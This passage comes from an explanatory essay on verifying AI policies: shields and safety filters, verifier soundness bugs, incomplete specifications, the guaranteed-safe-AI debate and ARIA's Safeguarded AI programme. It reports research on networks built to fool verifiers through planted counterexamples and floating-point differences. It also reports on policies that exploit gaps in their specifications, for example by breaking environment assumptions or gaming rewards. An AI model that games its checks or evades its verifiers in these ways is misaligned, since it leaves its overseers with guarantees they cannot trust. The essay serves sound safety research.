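The students' opinions of construction were more favorable than their results with it. In 2019, five said they would use CorC for verification and four preferred KeY. Most thought CorC was better for avoiding or fixing defects, because it linked a failed proof to a particular statement. Those who chose KeY liked its familiar syntax. The students in the second study also preferred CorC, although only two of them had produced a correct program with it, which suggests that confidence in a method is poor evidence about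 the programs it yields.

A later doctoral thesis, *Scaling Correctness-by-Construction* (Bordis, 2025), compared the two approaches without student participants, using proofs of 40 Java methods from a bank account system, an email client and a simulated lift. The prover completed all 40 proofs in CorC but only 34 when it had to verify whole methods afterwards. Among the 34 methods that both approaches could prove, CorC was faster on 22 and slower on 12. On average, its proofs took 18% less time for the email client and 24% more for the lift.

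The six extra proofs are the best evidence here that construction makes a proof easier to obtain, but the comparison didn't really test construction, because the Java code already existed and CorC translated it into refinement steps automatically. Bordis then added conditions that had to hold between the steps, which split each proof into smaller ones. The timings exclude the work of writing these conditions. Someone verifying a finished program could, in principle, split its proof in the same way.

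The same applies to policies. If a safe region is known, the proof can be split into single decisions, however the policy was built. Bordis found neither approach superior and recommends using them together. Thirteen of Brugger and colleagues' interviewees also favoured combining proofs with other methods, such as testing, or already did so.

### When the verifier is wrong

A proof tool is itself a program and may contain bugs. This qualifies the claim that origin doesn't matter, because two identical "safe" verdicts may deserve different degrees of belief. Let s be the share of a method's candidate policies that are safe, and e the share of unsafe candidates that the verifier wrongly passes. If it passes every safe candidate, then

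P(safe | passed) = s / (s + (1 − s)·e).

In an invented example, a verifier passes every safe policy and wrongly passes 1% of unsafe ones. If 99% of a method's candidates are safe, a policy that passes is safe with probability 99.99%. If only one candidate in a thousand is safe, the probability is about 9%, because the wrongly passed policies outnumber the safe ones ten to one. A loop that generates policies until one passes is particularly exposed to this problem. Careful construction raises the share of candidates that are safe, but so do good training and thorough testing before the check.

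Errors of this kind do occur. For *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) trained 26 networks to make mistakes on chosen inputs while behaving well on most others. The networks contained 206 planted counterexamples, hidden from the quick searches that verifiers usually run first. A verifier that declared any of these cases safe was certainly wrong. The test exposed bugs in three leading tools, Marabou, NeuralSAT and alpha-beta-CROWN, the last of which won the verification competition again in 2026.

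Comparing verifiers with one another can miss such bugs. Zhou and colleagues recount that Marabou appeared to prove every case in one set of problems at the 2023 competition. The result later turned out to be unsound because of a problem with an external solver. No other tool had found a counterexample, so there was no disagreement to expose the error.

General-purpose program verifiers have trouble with neural networks too. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) reports results for seven of them on 912 problems. Most runs ended without a verdict. Of the 970 that reached one, 213 (22%) were wrong, which is about 3% of all runs. Nearly all the wrong verdicts were false alarms, but one tool classified ten unsafe programs as safe.

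Even a verifier without bugs may prove something about a slightly different network from the one in use. Most proofs concern an ideal network that calculates with exact numbers, whereas computers round. A machine that keeps three significant digits and adds 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 from left to right gets 100, because each 0.4 disappears in the rounding. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which rounds to 101. Real computers keep many more digits, but the order of operations can still change the result, and that order may depend on the hardware and software.

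*Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) warned that floating-point errors can invalidate a verifier's guarantee. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, then proved that a verifier can bound the ideal network correctly and still miss outputs of the deployed one. They tested well-known verifiers on networks they had deliberately altered to behave differently in different computing environments, and every verifier wrongly passed some of them. An attacker could exploit this gap. In an unaltered network, rounding usually changes the output only slightly, so rounding matters most when a policy acts close to the limit its rule sets.

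Cases near the boundary also cause trouble in the competition. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, explain that earlier rules accepted counterexamples that met the conditions only within a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property while another "refuted" it, and in principle both answers could count as correct. Under the 2026 rules, a counterexample overrules another tool's proof only if it meets the conditions with no tolerance when the organisers run the network. A verdict very close to the boundary can still depend on the organisers' software and hardware.

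Synthesised policies have the same problem if they calculate with rounded numbers. A lookup table for a cart with whole-number distances and speeds avoids this, but so would a trained policy stored in the same kind of table.

One remedy is for the verifier to output a proof that a simpler, more reliable program can check. These proofs tend to be extremely large. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) reduced their size by 37% to 82% and the time needed to check them by 30% to 88%, but made verification 7% to 20% slower. Zhou and colleagues point out that existing methods of this kind work only with a particular verifier. Another approach is to prove parts of the verifier correct, as *Proving Termination and Correctness of the Partitioning Engine* (2026) does for one component of the tool VeRAPAk.

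Neither remedy removes the difference between the ideal network and the deployed one. Szász and colleagues suggest doing that by running the network in an environment that always performs its calculations in the same order, and having the verifier use that order and the same rounding rules.

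## Does training under a safety constraint make the policy itself safer?

A shield's guarantee covers the filtered policy, which is the network and shield together. People who call the result "intrinsically safe" may also mean that the bare policy, the network on its own, has become safe. This distinction matters whenever the shield might crash, respond too late, or interfere so often that somebody switches it off. A proof that the filtered policy is safe doesn't show that the bare policy is safe, and experiments show that it often isn't.

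### Why the proof doesn't cover the bare policy

A shield that replaces unsafe proposals without changing the reward does not train the learner to stop making them. The cart from the safety game, four cells from the wall at speed 2, could keep proposing to accelerate while the shield makes it hold its speed. Without the shield, the same policy would crash. The learner would need to experience that crash, or receive some substitute for it, to learn not to accelerate there.

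A pre-shield has the same effect. Suppose the network gives accelerating a probability of 50%, holding 30% and braking 20%. The pre-shield removes accelerating and rescales the other two to 60% and 40%. The cart is safe, but without the shield it would accelerate half the time. Training may raise that probability, because neural networks generalise between similar states and accelerating brings more reward when the cart is further from the wall.

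Engineers can give the learner a substitute for the crashes that the filter prevents, most simply by subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever the filter intervenes. Only experiments can show whether that is enough to make the policy itself safer.

### Testing 880 agents with and without a filter

In *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) trained 880 agents, using ten random seeds for each training set-up, and tested each agent with and without a filter. The agents had to balance a pendulum or dock one simulated spacecraft with another in two or three dimensions. The docking spacecraft started 100 to 150 metres away and had to obey a speed limit that became stricter as it approached.

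Half of the agents learned with PPO, which uses only experience from the current policy, and half with soft actor-critic (SAC), which also reuses older experience. The four types of filter combined two ways of intervening with two ways of determining when to intervene. A filter either switched to a backup controller at the last moment or adjusted the agent's action as little as possible. The timing depended on either a safe region that engineers had described in advance or a simulation of whether the backup controller could still keep the system safe.

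On the pendulum task, PPO agents trained behind a filter balanced equally well once it was removed, unless training had recorded the filter's actions as the agents' own. The harder two-dimensional docking task used a filter that simulated the backup controller and switched to it. PPO agents trained there without an intervention penalty docked in 92% of runs with the filter and 34% without it. Agents trained with the penalty docked in 73% of runs with the filter and 46% without it.

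A policy trained behind a filter can succeed about as often without it and still be unsafe. Agents trained without a penalty, behind a filter that switched at the edge of a predefined region, docked in 85% of runs with the filter and 83% without it. But without the filter, they broke the speed limit in 155 of the 230 steps in an average run. The table shows the average number of steps per run in which PPO policies trained behind each filter broke the speed limit when run without it.

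| Filter used in training | 2D, no penalty | 2D, penalty | 3D, no penalty | 3D, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switches, predefined region | 155 | 1 | 134 | 1 |
| Switches, simulated backup | 148 | 148 | 152 | 1 |
| Adjusts, predefined region | 127 | 153 | 133 | 6 |
| Adjusts, simulated backup | 115 | 156 | 90 | 78 |

Agents trained with neither a filter nor a penalty broke the limit in 126 to 144 steps per run in two dimensions and 135 to 175 in three. Training with a filter but no penalty therefore left most policies, once the filter was removed, about as unsafe as training with no safety measures. Agents trained without a filter but penalized for speeding broke the limit in about one step per run. An intervention penalty worked that well in three of the eight cases and nearly as well in a fourth.

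However, the penalty for speeding was at least 0.1 per step, while the penalty for an intervention was 0.001. Several filters also seem to have let some speeding through, because the agents' scores with the filter on were too low for intervention penalties alone to explain. If so, the speeding penalty may have contributed to some of the successes in the table. Hamilton and colleagues left the effect of the penalty's size to future work.

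They also tried recording the filter's action as if the agent had chosen it. PPO agents trained this way never docked without a filter, and on the pendulum they failed after an average of 65 steps out of 200. This method violates PPO's assumption that its data come from its own policy. The docking results are weak evidence about SAC, because its agents rarely docked even with a filter.

Hamilton and colleagues conclude that agents sometimes become dependent on their filter, and that the random seed partly determines which ones do. They found that the best general way to produce a policy that works well without a filter was to train it without one and penalize violations. Where training itself has to be safe, they recommend using a filter and penalizing the agent when the filter intervenes.

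Hamilton and colleagues also tried to reproduce earlier studies of safe learning from the original code, and report that almost all the claimed improvements disappeared under fair comparison. In some of the original comparisons, the safe agents had easier starting positions, the ordinary agents had to learn how to recover from a crash, or only the new method had its settings tuned. They give no figures for these attempts, so it is hard to tell how widespread the problem was. Their own experiment is now four years old and used small networks on three tasks, but it is still unusual in testing so many agents both ways.

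### What to tell the learner about an intervention

Krasowski and colleagues compared three ways of restricting an agent to safe actions. Masking works like a pre-shield, replacement swaps an unsafe action for a random safe one, and projection swaps it for the nearest safe one. They tested all three on a pendulum and a simulated quadrotor that had to hover, using five learning algorithms and ten random seeds for each.

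No agent trained with these methods broke a safety rule, while ordinary agents still broke them after training had converged. On the quadrotor, replacement earned the highest average reward and intervened less often than projection. Projection's disadvantage is that it moves every unsafe proposal to the edge of the safe set, so the agent explores the edge far more than the interior. Masking also earned less than replacement. Masking's intervention rate isn't directly comparable, because Krasowski and colleagues calculated it from the size of the set of safe actions.

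An intervention penalty produced the highest reward and the fewest interventions with both replacement and projection. The reward exceeded the average for ordinary agents. Recording the executed action instead of the proposed one helped with projection but lowered performance with replacement.

These results conflict with the small grid experiment by Alshiekh and colleagues, where punished agents found worse routes, and with Koenighofer and colleagues' advice to credit only the executed action. The best choice probably depends on the task and the learning algorithm, but there is better evidence for the penalty if an engineer wants the bare policy to improve.

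A low intervention rate is a good sign for the unfiltered policy, since it behaves exactly like the filtered policy until the filter first intervenes. But the rate is an average over steps, so even a low rate can include an intervention that prevented a crash.

### Whether a permanent filter lowers performance

If the filter stays on permanently, how the policy behaves without it matters less, and the main worry is that the filter might limit what the agent can achieve. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that the filter need not limit this in the long run. The theorem assumes a perfect filter, which changes every action that could take the agent out of the safe region and no others. It also assumes that training starts inside the safe region, that rewards are bounded, and that the environment, the rewards and the filter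 don't change over time.

The proof treats the filter as part of the environment and compares the best filtered policy with the best policy that never breaks the rule:

1. The best safe policy never proposes an action that the filter would change, so it earns the same reward with the filter as without it. The best filtered policy therefore earns at least as much.
2. Any policy becomes safe when it runs behind the filter, so the best filtered policy can't earn more than the best safe policy.

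The two must earn the same. Learning algorithms also keep their convergence guarantees, as they do behind a pre-shield.

The theorem doesn't cover how long learning takes or any reward lost to the safety rule itself, so a filter that allows only part of the safe region can still lower performance. The result also holds only if the policy runs with the same filter it was trained with, because an optimal policy may keep proposing unsafe actions that the filter replaces, like the cart that proposes accelerating.

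Nobody can compute a perfect filter for most robots, because exact methods handle only about six continuous state variables. Oh and colleagues tested their idea on a simulated car with more than 40 sensor readings, so they trained a fallback policy by reinforcement learning instead. One filter simulated whether this fallback could still bring the car to a safe stop, and it prevented every violation on two tasks, with five training runs each. The final reward matched or exceeded that of two methods without a filter. Another filter relied on a learned estimate of safety and allowed some violations, but fewer than occurred without a filter.

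### Learning to use a filter

A permanent filter works best when the policy has trained with it. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Turning Safety into Competence*, studied a game in which two four-legged robots each try to reach the other's end of a small field. A robot loses immediately if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision. Wu and colleagues first trained a filter against a simulated opponent that tried to make the robot fail, then trained the policy that plays the game with that filter active.

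This policy won 76.5% of its simulated games and avoided violations in 90.0%. Wu and colleagues also added the filter to four types of policy that had trained without one. The share of games without a violation rose by 3 to 22 percentage points, while win rates changed by only −5 to +7 points. In a version of the game with an attacker and a defender, three of the four types won less often with the filter, and one type's win rate fell from 68.1% to 46.0%. Wu and colleagues explain that policies trained without the filter keep proposing unsafe actions, so the filter keeps interrupting them.

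Wu and colleagues say that a policy trained behind the filter learns to "cooperate with the filter". This could mean that the policy stays away from danger, which would also make it safer without the filter, or that it relies on the filter to brake for it. Some of their observations suggest reliance. Feints and abrupt stops appeared earlier in training with the filter, which they attribute to the filter braking or steadying the robot near danger. They did not test the policy with its filter switched off, so the experiment cannot separate the two explanations.

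In trials on a real robot against a human opponent, the policy achieved its aim in 70% of both attacks and defences. It avoided violations in 80% of attacks and 90% of defences, with only ten trials of each. *FAITH* (2026) follows a similar plan, with no safety term in the task reward, and also evaluates the policy together with its filter. Such studies can justify keeping a filter, but they provide no evidence that removing it would be safe.

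### Improving the bare policy

Engineers can also use a filter during training with the aim of leaving it out afterwards. Cao and Borrelli (2026), in *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning*, train a network to imitate an expert controller and correct it as they go:

1. Adjust the network so that its actions move closer to the expert's.
2. For a sample of states, use the filter to find the safe action closest to the one the network proposes.
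3. Adjust the network towards these safe actions.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 several times, then return to step 1.

This gives the network the information that an ordinary shield withholds, which is how its own proposals should have been different. Adding a safety penalty to the imitation objective also provides some of this information, but the two goals then pull against each other. Suppose the expert's action is 3 and the largest safe action is 2. For actions above 2, a penalty method minimises

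½(a − 3)² + ½λ(a − 2)²,

where λ is the weight of the penalty. The solution is a = 2 + 1/(1 + λ), which is above the limit for every finite λ. With λ = 9, for example, the action is 2.1. Alternating steps don't require this compromise. If imitation pushes the action to 2.8 and each safety step halves the excess, three steps bring it to 2.1 and eight bring it to about 2.003.

Cao and Borrelli tested the method on a simulated racing car and ran the finished policies without a filter. They counted a run as a violation if the car left the track or pointed more than 90 degrees away from it.

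| Training method | Runs with a violation | Lap time |
|---|---|---|
| Imitate the expert | 15.3% | 5.144 s |
| Imitate the expert with a filter | 6.7% | 5.189 s |
| Imitate with a safety penalty, best weight | 5.8% | 5.136 s |
| Alternate imitation and safety steps | 1.0% | 5.139 s |

The expert had no violations with its filter, but the network that imitated it had violations in 6.7% of runs. *ActSafeGuard* also found, with robot arms, that safe demonstrations were not enough to make a policy safe. The alternating method produced policies that were much safer without a filter and had no slower laps, but training them took more computation.

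Training under a safety constraint doesn't guarantee that these policies are safe. Cao and Borrelli prove that, under certain conditions, the network's actions approach the safe set in the states used for training. The proof doesn't cover other states, and the racing task doesn't meet its conditions. Only 6% to 7.5% of the states needed a correction, and most of the resulting change to the network's actions occurred in states that needed none.

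The improvement seems to have come mainly from the training data. The method collects new examples by letting the partly trained network drive, so a safer network visits different states. When Cao and Borrelli trained new networks by plain imitation on data from an alternating run, 3.6% of test runs had a violation, compared with 30.6% when the data came from a plain imitation run. They still recommend a filter as a fallback.

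### What to test before removing a filter

Engineers can run the first test with the filter on. If the filter catches every real danger, the bare policy can fail only in runs where the filter would have intervened. So if the filter never intervenes in n independent runs under the conditions of actual use, the usual upper bound of about 3/n on its intervention rate also applies to the bare policy's failure rate. If it does intervene, engineers should find out what would have happened otherwise by switching the filter off in a simulator, or wherever a failure does no damage, and counting violations as well as completed tasks.

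The tests also need to push the system toward the failures the filter is meant to prevent. Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Act*, trained a policy to fly a simulated quadrotor, with a large penalty each time the filter intervened. In testing, the filter never intervened, even when they changed the quadrotor's mass by 30% or disturbed its thrust. They describe this as a property of the policy in the tested conditions, not a formal guarantee. The thrust test was also easy, because the filter monitored tilt while the disturbances affected height. On a simpler task, balancing a pole on a cart, the filter intervened in 0.04% of steps under normal conditions and 13.91% when the mass was 30% lower.

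A filter that stays on may still occasionally miss a needed intervention, and the risk grows with the number of interventions needed. In one of the docking experiments by Hamilton and colleagues, agents trained without a penalty caused an average of 137 interventions per run. In another, agents trained with a penalty caused about one. If a filter missed one intervention in 1,000, independently of the others, at least one miss would occur in about 13% of the first group's runs and 0.1% of the second's. A single miss may do no harm, but real failures can last longer and may happen when the agent needs help, for instance if a faulty sensor misleads both the policy and the filter. Engineers should therefore test whether the policy recovers when the filter is switched off at the moment it would intervene and kept off for different lengths of time.

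Each trained network needs its own tests, repeated after every update. The alternating method's seven violations in 720 racing runs all came from two of its six networks, and five came from one. An average over the six would make that network look much safer than it was. If even one failure would be unacceptable, tests are not enough, and removing the filter requires a proof that the policy stays inside the safe region on its own.

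## What if the specification leaves something out?

A policy can stay inside its safe region forever and still do harm, because the region excludes only what somebody marked as unsafe. The cart's rule is "never hit the wall", or G(d ≥ 0), and the safety game yields a policy that provably obeys it. Suppose a heavier vehicle follows two cells behind the cart, also at speed 3, and can lower its speed only at every second step. If the cart brakes as hard as it can, it stops after 2 + 1 = 3 cells. The heavier vehicle needs 2 + 2 + 1 + 1 = 6 cells, even if it starts braking at the same moment, so it runs into the cart. The cart could have avoided the collision by braking over six cells too, but no rule required it to, so the proof that the policy obeys its rule is still valid.

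### Missing, misstated and trivially satisfied requirements

The vehicle behind is a missing requirement. The designer would have wanted the cart to take it into account, but didn't write that down.

A requirement is misstated when its formula means something other than what the designer intended. Suppose the cart must stop promptly when somebody presses a button, and the designer writes G(button → F(v = 0)). The operator F sets no deadline. Since the cart only rolls forwards, any cart that never hits the wall must eventually stop, so it satisfies this formula even if the button isn't connected. The designer meant "within three steps", which is how long the cart needs to stop from full speed.

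Specialists make such mistakes too. Kress-Gazit and Torfah (2019), in *The Challenges in Specifying and Explaining Synthesized Implementations of Reactive Systems*, discuss an arbiter that issues grants nobody requested. They suggest G(r₁ ↔ F g₁) as one possible remedy. Taken literally, this formula forbids all future grants once a step passes without a request, so the next request makes the formula impossible to satisfy.

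A synthesis tool would at least report that formula as unrealisable. The button formula is more dangerous because it is too weak, so every proof attempt succeeds. Kress-Gazit and Torfah point out that a tool can explain why it failed on an overly strict specification, but gives no warning when it returns a policy for one that is too weak.

A policy can also satisfy a requirement without doing what the designer intended. A cart that never moves obeys "never hit the wall". If the environment model contains no orders, every policy, including staying parked, satisfies the conditional rule "whenever an order arrives, the cart eventually reaches the wall".

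### Why no proof can show that a specification is complete

Kress-Gazit and Torfah call a specification complete if every implementation that satisfies it also does what the user intends. They conclude that nobody can define completeness formally, because it depends on that intent. A proof compares one formal object with another, so to prove the cart's rules complete, somebody would first have to write down everything they want from the cart. That list would be a second specification, which might itself be incomplete.

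Tools can prove weaker properties, for example that the rules don't contradict one another, that some policy can satisfy them, or that they permit exactly one action in every situation. The last of these doesn't make a specification complete, because the one permitted action may be wrong in some situations. The rule "Brake as hard as possible from three cells away" permits the cart only one action at that distance, and the vehicle behind still hits it.

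### How designers look for gaps

Some trivial satisfaction is easy to detect automatically. Beatty and Bryant gave the first formal definition in 1994, as *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (2010) recounts. It covered rules of the form "whenever p, then q" that hold only because p never happens. Researchers later generalised it. A system satisfies a formula vacuously if some part of the formula makes no difference to the result. *LASA* (2025), which uses language models to help write security properties for chips, describes an efficient check:

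1. Verify that the system satisfies the formula.
2. Replace one part of the formula with "true" and verify again, then do the same with "false".
3. If the two results agree, that part is irrelevant, and the designer should find out why.

The check takes roughly as long as an ordinary verification multiplied by the length of the formula. It is harder if the same part of the formula occurs several times.

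The check works for the button formula. Replacing "button" with "true" gives "the cart always stops eventually", which holds, and replacing it with "false" gives a formula that holds automatically. The button makes no difference, which should alert the designer. But the check doesn't catch the parked cart. The formula G(d ≥ 0) has only one condition, and replacing it with "false" makes the formula fail, so the condition counts as relevant. A designer can catch this case by testing whether a policy that does nothing satisfies the whole specification.

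A designer can also look for redundant parts before any system exists. *Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2016) gives an example that amounts to "within 10 units of time, the speed exceeds 100, or it exceeds 80 within a further 10". The first condition adds nothing, because a speed above 100 is also above 80. A program can't detect this if it treats the two speed conditions as unrelated, so the paper's method first splits them into ranges that don't overlap. The replacement test can also give false alarms. *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* describes a formula that the test labels vacuous, although it isn't vacuous by any reasonable definition.

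To find missing or misstated requirements, a person has to compare the specification with what they want, which is hard to do by reading formulas. One practitioner whom Brugger and colleagues interviewed said that specifications "are harder to understand than the code", and another called transcribing the user's intent the bottleneck. Eleven of the 29 practitioners whose answers they analysed said that verification is feasible only with well-defined requirements, or of limited use without them.

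Example behaviours are easier to judge than formulas, and the most useful are runs on which two plausible specifications disagree. For the button, a tool could compare "eventually" with "within three steps" and show a cart that rolls another 20 cells after somebody presses the button, which anyone can see is wrong. But somebody has to propose the second specification, and comparing rules about walls and buttons will not produce an example with a vehicle behind the cart.

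Hazard analysis starts from the possible harm instead of the rule. For each action, the analysts ask what could happen if the cart takes it too early, too late, too strongly or not at all. If the cart brakes too late, it hits the wall. If it brakes too strongly, it may throw off its load or be hit from behind, so the specification also needs a limit on how hard the cart brakes. The analysis can still overlook something, but it makes the analysts consider the cart's surroundings as well as its formula.

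Another option is to learn the requirements from people's behaviour or judgements. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) describe serious problems with learning reward functions this way. Most sources of data fit several reward functions equally well, even with unlimited data. If operators always stop the cart at a yellow line two cells from the wall, the rule could be "keep two cells away" or "stop at the line", and more data from the same hall can't show which. Learned rewards are also sensitive to assumptions about how people choose, and hard to inspect.

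### How policies exploit gaps

A programmer who is told only that a cart must not hit a wall will still write a program that moves the cart, because the programmer knows it is meant to move. A synthesis tool lacks this background knowledge, so it treats any strategy that satisfies the formula as correct, including one that never moves the cart. The tool also decides whatever the designer left open. In an arbiter that Kress-Gazit and Torfah describe, the tool gave one client priority whenever two requests arrived together, although no requirement called for this. A user who objects has to add a requirement.

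A policy exploits an incomplete specification most directly when it can make the specification's assumptions about its environment fail, like the robot that holds the door shut to avoid delivering parcels. If breaking an assumption is the only way to satisfy the specification, the tool will return a policy that breaks it. *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis* (2019) prevents this by requiring that, at every point in a run, the environment still has some way to meet its assumptions about progress.

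A policy may also stop pursuing its goals once an assumption has failed for other reasons. *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (2014) gives the example of a flight-control system that must work as long as fewer than 100 planes arrive at once. When the 101st plane arrives, the specification no longer requires anything, and the system may stop separating the other planes. A human programmer would probably have written code that kept trying to separate them, but this is an inference from how the tools work, and hand-written code has gaps and errors of its own. One remedy is to score strategies by how well they keep their guarantees after an assumption fails.

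Trained policies also exploit gaps, usually in their reward. A drone that earns a point each time it enters its target cell may learn to fly in and out instead of landing. Dalrymple and colleagues cite experiments and theory on this problem and connect it to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. A stand-in for "harm" may match people's judgement in ordinary situations but diverge from it when a system optimises against the stand-in.

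Training a policy without a safety rule doesn't push it towards the rule's limits or gaps, but training it behind a shield or retraining it after a failed check can. Training finds only the gaps that the policy happens to reach while exploring, whereas an exact solver considers every strategy in its model.

### The debate over "guaranteed safe AI"

Dalrymple and colleagues want to extend this kind of assurance to far more capable AI systems. Their proposal, guaranteed safe AI, has three parts:

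- A **world model** describes mathematically how the AI system affects the world.
- A **safety specification** describes which effects are acceptable.
- A **verifier** produces a certificate, which others can check, that the system meets the specification in the world model.

The certificate may be a full proof or a bound on the probability of harm, and the proposal doesn't depend on how the AI system was made. Dalrymple and colleagues rank specifications on a scale from 0 to 7. Hand-written rules for a few simple properties are at level 3, and a specification that encodes everything people might want in every situation would be at level 7. They accept that specifications get harder to write as systems become more general. To specify that a chatbot never gives harmful advice, for example, somebody would have to define harm and predict what each user will do with the advice.

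Sceptics object that a proof covers only a formal description of the world, and that the harms people fear most are the hardest to describe formally. For example, a genuine photograph can misinform people when somebody posts it out of context, so no rule about the image alone can separate the harmful uses from the harmless ones. The objection succeeds for open-ended harms, and even some defenders of the approach don't recommend it for chatbots. They propose it for areas such as power grids and supply chains, where the unacceptable states are easier to list.

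The objection is weaker against narrow rules. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens. If a machine may make only sequences on an approved list, a proof about its software doesn't require a simulation of the human body. But the proof shows only that the machine follows the list, and biologists still have to decide which sequences are safe. Sceptics also argue that if such guarantees for physical systems were practical, some would already exist. Part of the reason may be that proofs take so much work. AI is now reducing that work, but easier proofs don't help people find the right rule.

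Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software testing tool, makes a different objection in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*: "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit". Somebody still has to show that the world model matches reality, and Hatfield-Dodds would rather spend that time asking directly what could go wrong and why.

Writing a specification moves the difficulty into the specification, but that can help, because people can discuss a one-line rule for the cart, whereas nobody can read the same rule off a neural network. This only helps if the specification is easier to inspect than the policy. That is true of "never hit the wall", but a precise definition of "never mislead anyone" might be as hard to check as the system itself. Asking directly what could go wrong may also produce an incomplete list. A proof can still add assurance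 about the items on the list, so the disagreement is over where to spend effort. Hatfield-Dodds wants formal verification to be one method among several.

One of several replies defenders have published to such criticisms is that a specification needn't capture human values, because it can conservatively forbid whole regions of states. This helps when the designer knows of a danger but not its exact limits, though it doesn't help with a danger that nobody has listed. For example, a cart that keeps five spare cells between itself and the wall can still brake too hard for the vehicle behind it.

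Another reply is that an engineer can verify that a cautious backup controller could still take over and recover, which is simpler than verifying safety. But recovering means returning to states that somebody has classified as safe, so any omission in that classification remains.

Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that most approaches to AI safety need some formal statement of what the system should do, so the difficulty isn't unique to theirs. That is a fair reply to anyone who claims an alternative avoids the problem, but it doesn't show that guaranteed safe AI handles it better. A stronger argument for the approach is that outsiders can check an explicit specification for omissions, and AI systems can help them by criticising drafts and generating cases on which two drafts differ.

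### ARIA's programme in late 2026

The main public test of these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Dalrymple launched it, and Nora Ammann, another contributor to *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, has since taken over as director. The programme has changed course twice. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that the agency had cancelled a plan to fund a specialised machine-learning team because general AI models were improving so fast that they would probably acquire the necessary skills anyway. ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for this work into tools for modelling and proof.

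ARIA then dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems and turned to cybersecurity. According to ARIA's programme page, *Safeguarded AI*, eight projects now share £22 million to test whether AI can help prove the security of software and hardware in real use. The earlier projects on physical systems may run to their scheduled end, and the programme finishes in late 2027.

ARIA attributes these changes to the pace of AI progress, not to trouble with specifications, so they don't show that the sceptics were right. But they move the programme into an area where specifications are comparatively easy to write. ARIA's call for cybersecurity proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), argues that purely software-based attacks have a bounded set of entry points that engineers could in principle describe in full. It excludes deception of staff, faulty configuration, compromised suppliers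 and physical side channels, such as the power measurements that broke Hall's smart card. It cites an estimate that purely digital attacks account for only 30% to 40% of the total cost of cyberattacks.

Even in this area, ARIA doesn't rely on proofs alone. In its call, ARIA warns that a specification may be incomplete and that its model of the attacker may omit real attacks, so it plans to have an independent red team attack the verified systems. Work runs in eight-week cycles, with six weeks to build and verify, one for the attack and one to review the results. ARIA scheduled the first projects to start in September 2026, so they have had little time to produce evidence.

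Ammann makes a point similar to Hatfield-Dodds's in the programme's revised thesis of May 2026. As AI takes over the search for proofs, "the trust base concentrates into the specs" and the assumptions around them, so people need to examine those most carefully. The programme therefore funds research on helping people state what they want and find hidden assumptions.

### Can language models write the specification?

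A language model can turn "stop promptly when somebody presses the button" into a formula within seconds, but success rates for related tasks can give a misleading impression of how reliable that formula is. ARIA's call cites a benchmark by Sergiu Bursuc and colleagues (2025) with 12,504 formal specifications. Standard language models produced code with a valid proof for 82% of the tasks in the language Dafny, 44% in Verus/Rust and 27% in Lean. These rates don't measure how well the models translate a user's request into a formula, because the models received finished specifications, as did the language model in *Natural Synthesis*. A model could score perfectly on both tests and still write "eventually" where the user meant "within three steps".

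An error rate for translation is harder to establish because researchers need a reference formula for each requirement, and a plain sentence often has several reasonable readings. A single accuracy figure also combines errors with very different consequences. If a translation is too strong, synthesis may fail or a verifier may return a counterexample, and somebody will probably investigate. The proof still succeeds when the translation is too weak, so nobody has a reason to check for the error.

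Small error rates add up across a specification. For example, if a model translated each requirement correctly with 98% probability, and its errors were independent, a specification with 50 requirements would have about a 36% chance (0.98⁵⁰) of being entirely correct.

Letting the model revise its translation of the intended rule until a proof succeeds makes it more likely that the proof won't establish that rule. Suppose a policy breaks the rule, and each new translation independently has a 5% chance of being weak enough for the policy to pass. After ten attempts, the chance that the policy has passed at least once is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. People should therefore approve the specification before the search for a proof begins, and approve any later changes to it.

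### Which defects affect which approach

Some of these defects mainly harm policies built from the specification. If the designer specifies "never hit the wall" but forgets to state the goal, full synthesis may produce a cart that stays parked. A cart trained to make deliveries won't stay parked, because its reward supplies the goal, and checking it against the rule afterward is still useful. The same is true of a shielded cart. Assumptions that the policy can break are also mostly a problem for synthesis, as long as nobody uses the rule to train the policy.

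If the specification omits a harm, sets too loose a limit or depends on a condition that never occurs in the model, a proof after training that the policy meets it is just as weak as a guarantee built into the policy.

| Defect | Policy built to the specification | Trained policy checked later | What can reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No goal stated | May do nothing | Little effect, since the reward supplies a goal | Testing a policy that does nothing |
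| Assumption the policy can break | May break it to escape its duties | May break it by accident | Stricter synthesis, or an audit of the policy |
| Condition that never occurs in the model | Empty guarantee | Equally empty guarantee | Check for trivial satisfaction |
| Rule too strong | No policy, or an overcautious one | Rejection of acceptable behaviour | Failed synthesis or a counterexample |
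| Rule too weak, or a foreseeable harm missing | Harm not covered | Harm not covered | Example behaviours, hazard analysis or a second specification |
| Harm nobody has foreseen | Harm not covered | Harm not covered | Open-ended testing, or an accident |

Only open-ended testing can reveal an unforeseen harm before it happens in use, and most automated testing isn't open-ended. A million simulated runs that check only whether d stays at or above 0 will never reveal the danger to the vehicle behind, because the simulator contains no such vehicle and the score wouldn't register a collision from behind. The test has to take place where the unlisted harm can occur, with an observer who is free to report anything that looks wrong. A few days on a real track with other traffic might expose the problem with the cart's braking.

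## What if the policy meets a situation its model does not contain?

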